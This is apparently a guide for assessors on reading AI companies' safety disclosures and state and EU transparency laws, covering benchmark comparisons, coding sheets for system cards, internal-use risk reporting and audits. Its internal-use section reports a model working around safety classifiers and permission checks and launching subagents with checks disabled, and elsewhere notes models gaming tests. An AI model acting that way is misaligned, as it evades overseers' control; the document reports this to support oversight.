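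| Comparison group | Human experts, who averaged 0.221, and two earlier Claude models | Partly clear: the highest score the testers had seen, with no other figures | No |
| Threshold | The experts' average | None given with the result | No |
| Who ran it | Anthropic | SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped develop the test | Yes, and the answers differ |

Of the 14 cells for the two models, six are full, four are partly full and four are empty. Only one of the seven questions has a clear answer from both companies.

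The first row is unclear because Anthropic gives two accounts of which version it tested. It says in one place that it ran all the evaluations in its risk section on the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it says that several scores on automated tests for known weapons, a group that includes the VCT, came from an earlier helpful-only version. The second account is probably right, because it is more specific and explains that the final version tended to refuse these tasks. It still doesn't show which version produced the 0.58.

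How testers count refusals could greatly change Astra's score. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 20 and answers 46 correctly. It scores 57.5% (46/80) if the testers exclude the refused questions, as SecureBio did, but 46% if they count refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI doesn't report how many VCT questions Astra refused.

The two companies may not have used the same version of the test, either. Anthropic had recently updated its version to support newer models' reasoning settings. The update lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. Since a software update can move a score by four points, the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Astra is too small to justify ranking one above the other.

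An assessor can still reasonably draw the weaker conclusion that both companies' models outperformed the human experts on this test. Both scores are more than twice the experts' average of 0.221, and none of the uncertainties seems large enough to close that gap. For example, Astra would have had to refuse about 62% of the questions for its score on the whole test to fall to the experts' average.

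A low score needs the same care. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins bound to a target. It scored 0.0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test gave credit for naming the one correct protein, guessing one each time would have scored about 20%, so the zero might reflect how Astra answered rather than what it knew. OpenAI had also found that earlier versions of the model could infer the number of correct answers from the name of a setting, and it retired the test.

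Both companies used two of the same public cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but their ExploitBench results are less directly comparable because OpenAI had changed its scoring method and software. The changes slightly raised scores overall, and Astra then scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI warned that this result might be inflated because the model had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one from 2024 that it had memorized.

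Both companies have since released newer models, and an assessment of the companies' current abilities should cover them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and AI self-improvement, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The same seven questions apply to the results behind those ratings.

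### Comparing the companies' conclusions

The companies' overall conclusions on biology are easier to compare than their scores. Each company has a lower threshold for helping a relative novice with a known threat and a higher one for helping to develop a new threat. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past its lower threshold, CB-1, but judges it to be below the higher one, CB-2. OpenAI applies the safeguards for its lower threshold, High, to Astra and says it is beginning to prepare for future models that may cross the higher one, Critical.

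The two companies' judgements agree, but they are based on different evidence. For the higher threshold, Anthropic used expert reviews, a planning exercise and two tests of biological design developed with the company Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI used a set of prediction tasks. In one, models predicted how well three bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.75 for this task after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.42. OpenAI acknowledged that the threshold was difficult to set, so the gap shows that Astra fell well short of a provisional threshold, but not how far it is from helping someone develop a weapon.

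Anthropic's planning exercise shows why the comparison group matters. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant-disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

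However, all five teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how much of the generalists' success came from it. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is their opinion, not a measured difference. With only five teams, the result could also depend heavily on who took part.

The expert reviews have a similar weakness because their results depend on the reviewer. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero, the score for no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. An assessor should report this spread, because an average would hide it.

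Anthropic also explains why it placed the model below CB-2. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures until someone challenged it. These findings are more useful than the verdict alone because an outside expert with suitable access could look for the same weaknesses. But Anthropic doesn't define how many weaknesses a model must have, or how severe they must be, to stay below the threshold, so an assessor can't derive the verdict from the results and should attribute it to the company.

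The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that the wording of a framework can matter as much as the results. An assessor should therefore check which version of the framework the company applied.

### Redactions and details left out

SB 53 applies the same redaction rules to release reports as to frameworks. But because the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, a company can leave out a great deal by writing a short summary. It doesn't have to explain these omissions, because they aren't redactions.

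OpenAI, for example, describes its section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report that contains details unsuitable for publication, such as information that might help attackers. The company used the internal report in deciding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Outsiders can read much of the reasoning and the conclusion, but they can't tell whether the missing details weaken that conclusion.

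OpenAI gives more specific reasons elsewhere. It withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. This is a strong reason for secrecy, but it should weaken once the flaws are fixed. OpenAI also kept its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private but shared them with selected outside experts for feedback. The experts' involvement is some reassurance that the scenarios are sensible, though readers don't know what the experts said.

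An assessor should record each omission, the company's reason for it, and whether that reason is likely to stop applying. For the software flaws, checking again after a few months would make sense. For the biological scenarios, the details may never become safe to publish, so asking one of the outside experts for a statement would be more realistic.

Both companies disclose who else tested their models, but the extent of outside involvement is hard to compare. Anthropic writes that it ran most of its evaluations in-house. OpenAI names SecureBio for biology, Irregular for cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research for alignment. Neither company says what share of the evidence behind a release decision came from outsiders.

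### Risk from internal use

Companies usually use their strongest models internally before releasing them. The risk summaries about internal use that go to the state are confidential, so the company largely decides what the public learns about that use from a release report.

Both September cards contain some of this information. OpenAI describes the controls it placed on internal use of Astra, including encryption of the model's weights, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet the new rules until the work complied. The section doesn't specify how many employees have access, how long the model works without human direction, or how much of its work people review.

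Anthropic reports that its monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursue a goal of its own. The percentage is hard to interpret without the total number of monitored completions. If Anthropic monitored 100 million, for example, there could have been almost 10,000 cases.

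Two papers from 2026 propose what companies should report. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, set out a single format for California, New York and the EU. They divide the danger into misbehavior by the AI itself and misuse by insiders, such as an employee who steals a model. For each, a company would report on three factors:

| Factor | For misbehavior by the AI | For misuse by insiders |
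|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on software and AI research tasks | How much more the internal model helps than public ones do |
| Motive | Tests that tempt the model to misbehave; records of past misbehavior | Staff vetting and records of security violations |
| Opportunity | The model's permissions and the systems that monitor it | Who has access, and what would stop them misusing it |

They recommend a new report whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. California's default is a summary every three months. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. With a gap that short, a company could start using a model and release it between two quarterly summaries, so the state might learn of the internal risk only after the release. Requiring a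 report when internal use begins would avoid this.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Companies would disclose, for example, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether they have tested if their models can fool the systems monitoring them. The paper defines an internal model by what the company uses it for, so a publicly available model counts if the company uses it for tasks such as AI research or training other models. Delaney and colleagues would include a public model only if the internal version had greater abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

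Companies have reasons to resist such disclosures. If a company reported that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own research. A description of its monitoring could help attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues think companies could avoid most of these problems by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. They accept that a company's reputation could still suffer if outsiders found its practices alarming.

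The papers differ on whether the public should see figures on employee access. Charnock and colleagues list the approximate number and seniority of employees with access as an example disclosure, without reserving it for regulators. Delaney and colleagues would put access figures in a confidential annex with the rest of the information on insiders, because a malicious employee could use that information as a guide. This argument seems more persuasive for detailed access controls than for a rough headcount, which would be of little use to such an employee and would help outsiders judge how widely a company uses an unreleased model.

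Neither proposal is a legal requirement, so a company that leaves these questions unanswered has not necessarily broken the law. An assessor can still use the questions to describe what is unknown. For Astra, an assessor could write that OpenAI has described its internal safeguards but that its section on internal use doesn't show how much of the model's work people review.

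## Building a record over time from release reports

SB 53 requires a report at every release of a frontier model, so one developer's reports should form a dated series. Most assessments are snapshots, and the International AI Safety Report appears only about once a year. OpenAI published system cards for five successive leading models between 5 February and 3 September 2026, or one about every seven and a half weeks. These cards are a good record of what OpenAI decided and when, but a patchy record of what its models could do, because OpenAI kept changing the tests. This makes it hard to measure how fast the models were improving, even for an assessor who codes all five cards in the same way.

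### The coding sheet

The assessor fixes the columns before reading any report, then adds a row for each result. The last column marks a break, meaning any change that makes a score hard to compare with the one before it. These rows come from OpenAI's cards:

| Date (2026) | Model | Risk area | Test | Score | Conditions | Level assigned | Outside evaluator | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
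| 5 Feb | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Cyber Range | 80% | 15 scenarios, 16 tries at each | High | None | Several new scenarios |
| 5 Mar | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Cyber | Cyber Range | 73% | Same | High | None | General model, not a coding one |
| 23 Apr | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Cyber Range | 93% | Same | High | None | – |
| 9 Jul | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Cyber Range | Not reported | – | High | – | Test dropped |
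| 9 Jul | GPT-5.6 Sol | Biology | TroubleshootingBench | 48.0% | Treatment of refusals not stated | High | None | – |
| 3 Sep | GPT-6 Astra | Biology | TroubleshootingBench | 48.4%, or 63.5% counting refusals as correct | Both scores given | High | None | Second score added |

The row without a score matters as much as the others. Cyber Range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Without that row, a reader could not tell whether the series ended in April because OpenAI dropped the test or because the assessor stopped checking.

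If a later card gives a new score for an old model, the assessor should add a row with the later date and leave the original row unchanged. The level column should also note the basis for each rating, since OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution but concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had earlier announced only that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It also helps to record whether outside evaluators published their own account, as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio did in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

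### Five cards and 28 tests

The example series consists of five OpenAI system cards: the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra card. It leaves out addenda and cards for specialized products. Across the series, OpenAI reported 28 named tests of its models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, if a revised test counts as the same test.

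Only four of the 28 tests appear in every card, and all four are about biology. OpenAI ran nine tests in February and 21 in September, but four of the original nine were the only ones still in use. By September it had dropped seven of the 28 tests and was reporting two others for the last time. Six of the September tests were new. Of the 13 older tests still in use, at least six had changed in their questions, scoring or conditions. For example, the virology test went from 350 questions to 322.

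The four biology tests don't show a clear trend either. Between July and September, the plain scores barely changed on three of them: 55.5% to 55.8% on virology, 43.5% to 41.4% on fixing published laboratory protocols, and 48.0% to 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols. But OpenAI also gave September scores that count refusals as correct, and on TroubleshootingBench that score is 15 points higher. OpenAI didn't specify in the July card how it treated refusals on these three tests, so the assessor can't be sure which September score to compare.

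OpenAI attributes most of the apparent jump to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often. On the fourth test, which covers practical laboratory know-how, the two September scores differ by 26.7 points, or 16 of the 60 questions. GPT-5.3-Codex refused 8.3% of the time on the same test in February. As models refuse more, the plain score increasingly understates their knowledge, while the adjusted score counts every refusal as knowledge. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and TroubleshootingBench, which would leave two of the original nine.

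### A trend from an outside tester

The most useful series comes from Irregular, which tested all five models. The first two columns of scores below are from CyScenarioBench, its test of long, multi-stage attacks. The last two are average success rates on shorter exercises that each test a single skill.

| Model | Long attacks solved | Average success on long attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading detection |
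|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | – | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 of 11 | 11% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 | 26% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | 100% | 52% |

The models became much better at long attacks and at exploiting flaws, but no better at avoiding detection. If the gains had come only from Irregular getting better at drawing out the models' abilities, evasion would probably have improved somewhat too.

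The test of long attacks had one fewer challenge by September, so the 59% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures. However, the later cards also give results for the previous model. OpenAI reported in April that GPT-5.4 had averaged 9%, compared with 11% in the March card. The July card implies about 25% for GPT-5.5, and the September card implies 27% for Sol. An assessor can therefore compare each model with its predecessor using figures from the same card, which gives gains of 17, 3 and 32 percentage points. The restated scores differ from the originals by only a point or two, so the trend is upward whichever ones the assessor uses.

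February's score of zero is harder to compare with the other results. OpenAI reported that Irregular ran its shorter exercises that month in OpenAI's coding tool, with web search on. By September, Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. According to the March card, the older GPT-5.2 also solved one long attack, so the newer coding model's zero may be partly due to the test set-up.

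In other tests, the restated scores differ much more. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in the July card and 34 of 226 (15%) in the September card. Astra solved 86 of 226 (38%). Comparing Astra with the July figure would suggest that the success rate almost quadrupled, but within the September card it rose by a factor of 2.5.

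### Tests that stop measuring

Some breaks occur because a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real problems in open-source software, was long a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

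Memorization raises scores, while faulty grading keeps even a perfect model below 100%. Memorization followed by a ceiling from faulty grading could produce a series that rises and then flattens, which would look like fast progress followed by a slowdown. The assessor should end the series in February 2026 and also flag the earlier scores, since both faults existed before OpenAI reported them.

A test that no longer serves its original purpose can still have other uses. In March, OpenAI still used SWE-bench Verified problems to check whether a model could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. That score depends on whether the model follows the instruction, so a faulty answer key matters less.

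OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, became too easy even after OpenAI replaced them. For the July card, OpenAI chose 63 new challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, but Sol scored 96.7% on them in the same card. OpenAI had retired the test by September, so the new set appeared in only one of the five cards.

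Low scores can mislead as well. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. In March, the best of the compared models solved 8.3%. OpenAI used the low scores, along with other test results, to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement. In July it dropped the test, partly because some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Part of the evidence for the earlier ratings was therefore weaker than it seemed, though the ratings may still be correct. The assessor should go back and mark those rows.

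### Renamed categories and moved thresholds

OpenAI kept the names High and Critical across its reports, so its cybersecurity ratings are easy to follow. It renamed some categories of harmful content. In July "violence" became "gore", but the test stayed the same, so the change needs only a note. OpenAI also merged "harassment" into "hate", which ends the old records for both categories.

A developer can change a threshold without changing the name of the level. Between April and July, OpenAI lowered its warning threshold for predicting protein binding from 50% to 30% and raised the one for designing DNA sequences from 80% to 90%. A model that scored 40% on the protein test would have been below the threshold in April and above it in July. The models scored well below both thresholds, so the changes did not affect any rating in this series. Similar changes could easily affect ratings in another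 series, so the sheet should record the threshold next to the score.

### Reports on several models

The July card covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI rated all three High in cybersecurity but tested only Sol in the exercise it used to rule out the Critical level, reasoning that the other two were less capable. This is sensible, but the record's rows for Terra and Luna should be marked "inferred from Sol". Anthropic likewise drew a conclusion about Claude Mythos 5's resistance to attacks and applied it to Claude Fable 5 "by extension". For each of the four biology tests, the text of the July card gives the highest score in the family. Sol had the highest score on three and Terra on the fourth, so a row labeled just "GPT-5.6" would combine results from two models.

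An assessor also cannot rely on a product name to track progress from one model family to the next. Sol was the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, but the most capable GPT-6 model at release was Astra. A series that went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol could show a much smaller gain than one that went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

### When an update counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 requires a new report when a developer has "substantially modified" an existing frontier model, but it doesn't define the phrase. "Substantially" could refer to how much the developer retrained the model, how much its abilities changed, or how much riskier it became. A little extra training that removed a model's refusals might be substantial only in the last sense.

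OpenAI has published reports on many releases that were not clearly new models. It published an earlier card for the GPT-5.6 family when it gave a small group of trusted partners a preview, and it reported separately on an update to the family in August. *Deployment safety*, the page that lists OpenAI's cards, includes October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. An appendix to the Astra card covers a product that runs on Astra, the always-on agents that OpenAI calls dots. OpenAI may have published some of these reports voluntarily, so they don't show that it thought the law required one each time.

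Models may also change without a new report. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores come from later versions of older models. In March it reported that GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on HealthBench, a test of health advice, with answers averaging 3,311 characters. In its July card, it reported 55.7% for the same model, before any adjustment for length, with answers averaging 2,275 characters. Either the model or the way OpenAI ran the test had changed. An outsider can't tell which, let alone whether a change to the model would count as substantial.

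The best an assessor can do is give each report its own rows and label the release as a new model, an update or a new product built on an existing model. If an update has no report, they should not record a breach unless other evidence shows how much the model changed. They should also check the test settings, because even results from the same report may come from very different conditions. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and its capability tests at the highest.

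### What the record supports

The series is reliable for dates and assigned levels. An assessor can write that OpenAI rated its leading models High in cybersecurity in four successive cards, then Critical on 3 September 2026. OpenAI rated all five models below High in AI self-improvement, but rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November. It therefore first assigned that level between the September and November cards, and the intermediate releases might narrow the date. These are the dates of OpenAI's decisions, though, and a model may have had the ability for weeks before its release.

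The record also shows who tested the models. Irregular appears in all five cards, and SecureBio first appears in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.5 for biology and cybersecurity, but the next two cards do not name it among the outside evaluators of those abilities. The cards don't explain the omission, which is a reason to ask OpenAI or the center about it but doesn't show that either one refused.

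The series cannot be used to calculate how fast capability grew, because the test had only ten or eleven challenges and OpenAI chose when to release each model. Average success on Irregular's long attacks rose by 3 points in the 77 days between the April and July cards and by 32 points in the next 56 days. The average daily gain was about 15 times larger in the second period, but equal gains in percentage points do not necessarily reflect equal gains in ability, since going from 30% to 60% may be easier or harder than going from 5% to 35%.

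A fixed core of tests would make such estimates much more credible. Developers would run the same private questions at every release, with the same tools, time limits and treatment of refusals, and run them again on the previous model. The questions would have to range from easy to far beyond current models' abilities, or models would saturate the core as quickly as they did OpenAI's capture-the-flag set. An outside organization could keep the questions secret and replace some over time, running the old and new ones together for at least one release. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it reported results for two biology tests it was retiring and for their replacements.

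A fixed core of tests might understate what a newer model can do, because the tools and time limits would be old. Developers would still need to publish a separate result from their best attempt to draw out each model's abilities, and the assessor would have to keep those results out of the trend.

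## Preparing for registers and reports that have not begun

By December 2026 no developer had published anything under New York's RAISE Act. The act's official contents page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the date the whole article takes effect. An assessor who finds no New York documents before then should log them as "not yet due". Illinois has a similar law with later deadlines, and the EU plans a public database of high-risk AI systems. Assessors can already work out what the documents and the database will contain, and can save evidence now that would be hard to reconstruct later.

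### What New York adds to California's documents

Most of New York's documents will be the same as California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to align with California's SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine recounts. A system card can serve as the release report in both states.

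The amended New York text might require more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The New York text, which the New York State Senate publishes in full, requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" input from outside evaluators describes an approach, but hardly gives a detailed account of how the company handles outside evaluation. No court or regulator has decided whether the difference in wording has any legal effect, and companies may keep their current text.

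Large frontier developers need a published framework when New York's law takes effect on 1 January, but release reports are due only when a model is released. GPT-6.2 came out in November, so New York won't require a report for it unless OpenAI substantially modifies it. An assessor should therefore not expect a batch of new reports in the first week of January.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic release report, but the section on civil penalties covers only large developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Small developers face no equivalent penalty, so their reports are more likely to be missing.

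### Which registration data will be public

Large frontier developers must also register with a new state body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and developers have until 1 January to register. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section on registration, lists what they must file.

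| Information filed | Will the public see it? |
|---|---|
| The developer's identity and business names | Its name, yes, because DIGIT must publish a list of developers that have filed; the act doesn't mention the other names |
| Main address and New York offices | Unclear |
| Owners: for a private company, anyone who holds at least 5%, or did in the past five years; for a listed company, only holders of 50% or more | Unclear |
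| Three contacts for official inquiries | No |
| Anything else DIGIT asks for | Unclear |

The act excludes only contact details from the published list. The legislature may have expected DIGIT to publish the rest, but a list of company names alone would also satisfy the wording, so an assessor can count only on the names.

The ownership data may still be obtainable. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from New York's public-records law, but it does not exempt registration statements. Someone could request a private AI company's statement to learn who owns it, although the records law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, might apply.

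Even a list of names would be useful, because an assessor collecting frameworks currently has to guess which companies meet the revenue and computing thresholds. A company's presence on an official list would settle the question. Its absence would prove less, since the company might fall below a threshold, stay out of New York, or have failed to register. The specific penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links registration to the million-dollar fines, but the act reserves those for specified violations, such as failing to publish or transmit a required document. It's arguable whether a registration statement counts as a required document.

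The list will name companies, not models. It won't show how many models a company has released or which of them exceed the computing threshold, so assessors will still need their own list of models.

### New York's power to require more

The legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" in the act's findings, but the act sets no standard format. DIGIT could partly fix this. It can adopt rules to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. Without a rule on sending frameworks, developers only have to post them on their own websites, and New York will have no central collection.

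It is too early to know how DIGIT will use this power. The office was still very small in the autumn. On 21 September, Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 17 November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act and was still recruiting for it.

A new research centre at the state university in Binghamton may be more valuable to assessors. According to Chip Dispatch, it has 55 million dollars in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. If the centre publishes its evaluations, assessors would have independent evidence that the act doesn't require developers to provide.

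DIGIT must also produce an annual report from January 2028, with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The definition of these incidents is as narrow as California's, so the first report could contain very few or none. A low number would be weak evidence that models were behaving safely. Anonymisation will also make it hard to connect an incident to a particular model. The act requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders but doesn't expressly require publication.

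Other proposals would add evidence, though not all of it would be public. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would inform regulators but give outside assessors no new evidence. A proposed successor to the act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026).

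### The Illinois audit

Illinois has already passed an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template. New York's legislature had originally passed a similar audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

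| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Release report | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Apparently from January 2027 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | By 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | By 1 January 2027, renewed every year |
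| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

It is unclear when Illinois will start requiring release reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its main duties start in 2028. The law itself, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the requirements for frameworks and audits in 2028 but gives no separate date for release reports. The reports therefore seem to be due from 2027, even though the part on catastrophic risk refers to assessments under a framework that Illinois won't yet require.

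Two of Illinois's additions could help assessors a good deal. The first requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". At present an assessor may have to copy figures by hand from a 200-page PDF. A developer can still publish the summaries inside a system card, but an ordinary PDF might not satisfy the format rule. The law doesn't prescribe common fields, however, so if only one of two companies' files has a field for the number of attempts, their results won't be comparable even though software can read both files.

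The audit is the larger addition. Every year, a large frontier developer must hire a third party to check its compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, release reports and public statements. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

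The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls
- who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

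These audit reports could answer questions that outsiders can't. For example, OpenAI's framework commits the company to hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. An auditor could read the internal records and check whether the company carried out the review the framework describes. The audit also covers the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, so the public might at least learn whether a company filed them.

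But the law requires a compliance audit, not model testing. OpenAI gives no figure for "acceptable" risk, so an auditor could confirm that someone made a decision without being able to judge whether it was right. A company with an undemanding framework will also find it easier to pass. If the published report lists no material deviations, an assessor can write that an outside auditor found the company substantially followed its own rules, but shouldn't cite the report as evidence that the company's models are safe. Assessors should also check how much the company redacted, and read the methods section before the verdict.

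The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, favours starting with compulsory disclosure because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. That is a fair argument against fixing safety thresholds in law, but it is less persuasive against a common reporting format, since a form can include a field for the number of attempts a model had without setting that number.

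### What the EU database will contain

The European database covers uses of AI and is much broader in reach than the state laws. Under Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act, companies will register systems intended for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. Annex VIII lists the fields in each registration.

| Who registers | Main information | Where it goes |
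|---|---|---|
| Provider of a listed high-risk system | Name and purpose of the system, the data it uses and its basic logic, whether it is still on the market, the countries where it is available, instructions for use | Public section |
| Provider that considers a system in a listed area not to be high-risk | Name, purpose and status of the system, with the grounds for the exemption | Public section |
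| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Its own name, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of effects on fundamental rights and data protection | Public section |
| Any of these, for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control | A shorter set of fields | Closed section, open only to the Commission and certain national authorities |
| Provider of a system for critical infrastructure | Set nationally | National registers |

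Private companies that use a high-risk system don't have to register. For a hiring tool, the database should therefore show who sells it and in which countries, but not which companies use it. For a system that decides on benefits, it should also show which public bodies use it. Assessors won't see individual entries for policing or border control systems, and the Act doesn't require a public count of them.

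The Digital Omnibus, the amendments of July 2026, postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, so the database is unlikely to fill before then. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Article 49 doesn't require providers to register those systems unless they are also on the list of sensitive uses, so the database probably won't grow much on that date.

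The Omnibus could have removed one of the most useful parts of the database, the entries for exempted systems. A provider can exempt a system in a listed area if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents into categories. In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending the duty to register such systems, but the Council and the Parliament restored it during the negotiations. An assessor should check the final version of Annex VIII for what these entries must include.

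Without those entries, an assessor who couldn't find a hiring tool in the database couldn't tell whether its provider had claimed an exemption or ignored the law. The entries will also show how common exemption claims are. If providers in one field register 50 systems as high-risk and 200 as exempt, most of the registered systems in that field avoid the main safety duties because their own providers judged them exempt.

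The database will be incomplete even if everyone complies. Systems in use before the start date fall under the rules only once their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool that a company has sold unchanged since 2025 may never appear. Counts from 2028 will therefore mostly cover new and redesigned systems, and a rising total will partly reflect old systems being replaced.

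### What a register can show about real-world use

A complete register would show which systems exist, what their providers intend them for and where they are available, but not how often people use them or with what effect. The entries for a hiring tool that has screened 300 applicants and one that has screened 3 million could look the same, because Annex VIII has no fields for the number of users, the number of decisions, error rates or complaints. Providers report serious incidents separately to national authorities.

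Annex VIII also has no field for the general-purpose model inside a system. If hundreds of European hiring tools ran on the same model, a flaw in it could affect all of them. The database wouldn't show that the tools shared a model unless providers chose to mention it in their descriptions.

Existing registers give some idea of how far to trust even the basic entries. The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022 and left participation largely voluntary. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey in which 70 central-government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of them, or about 22, were in the register. An estimate of the number of AI systems in central government based on the register would have been too low by a factor of about 20.

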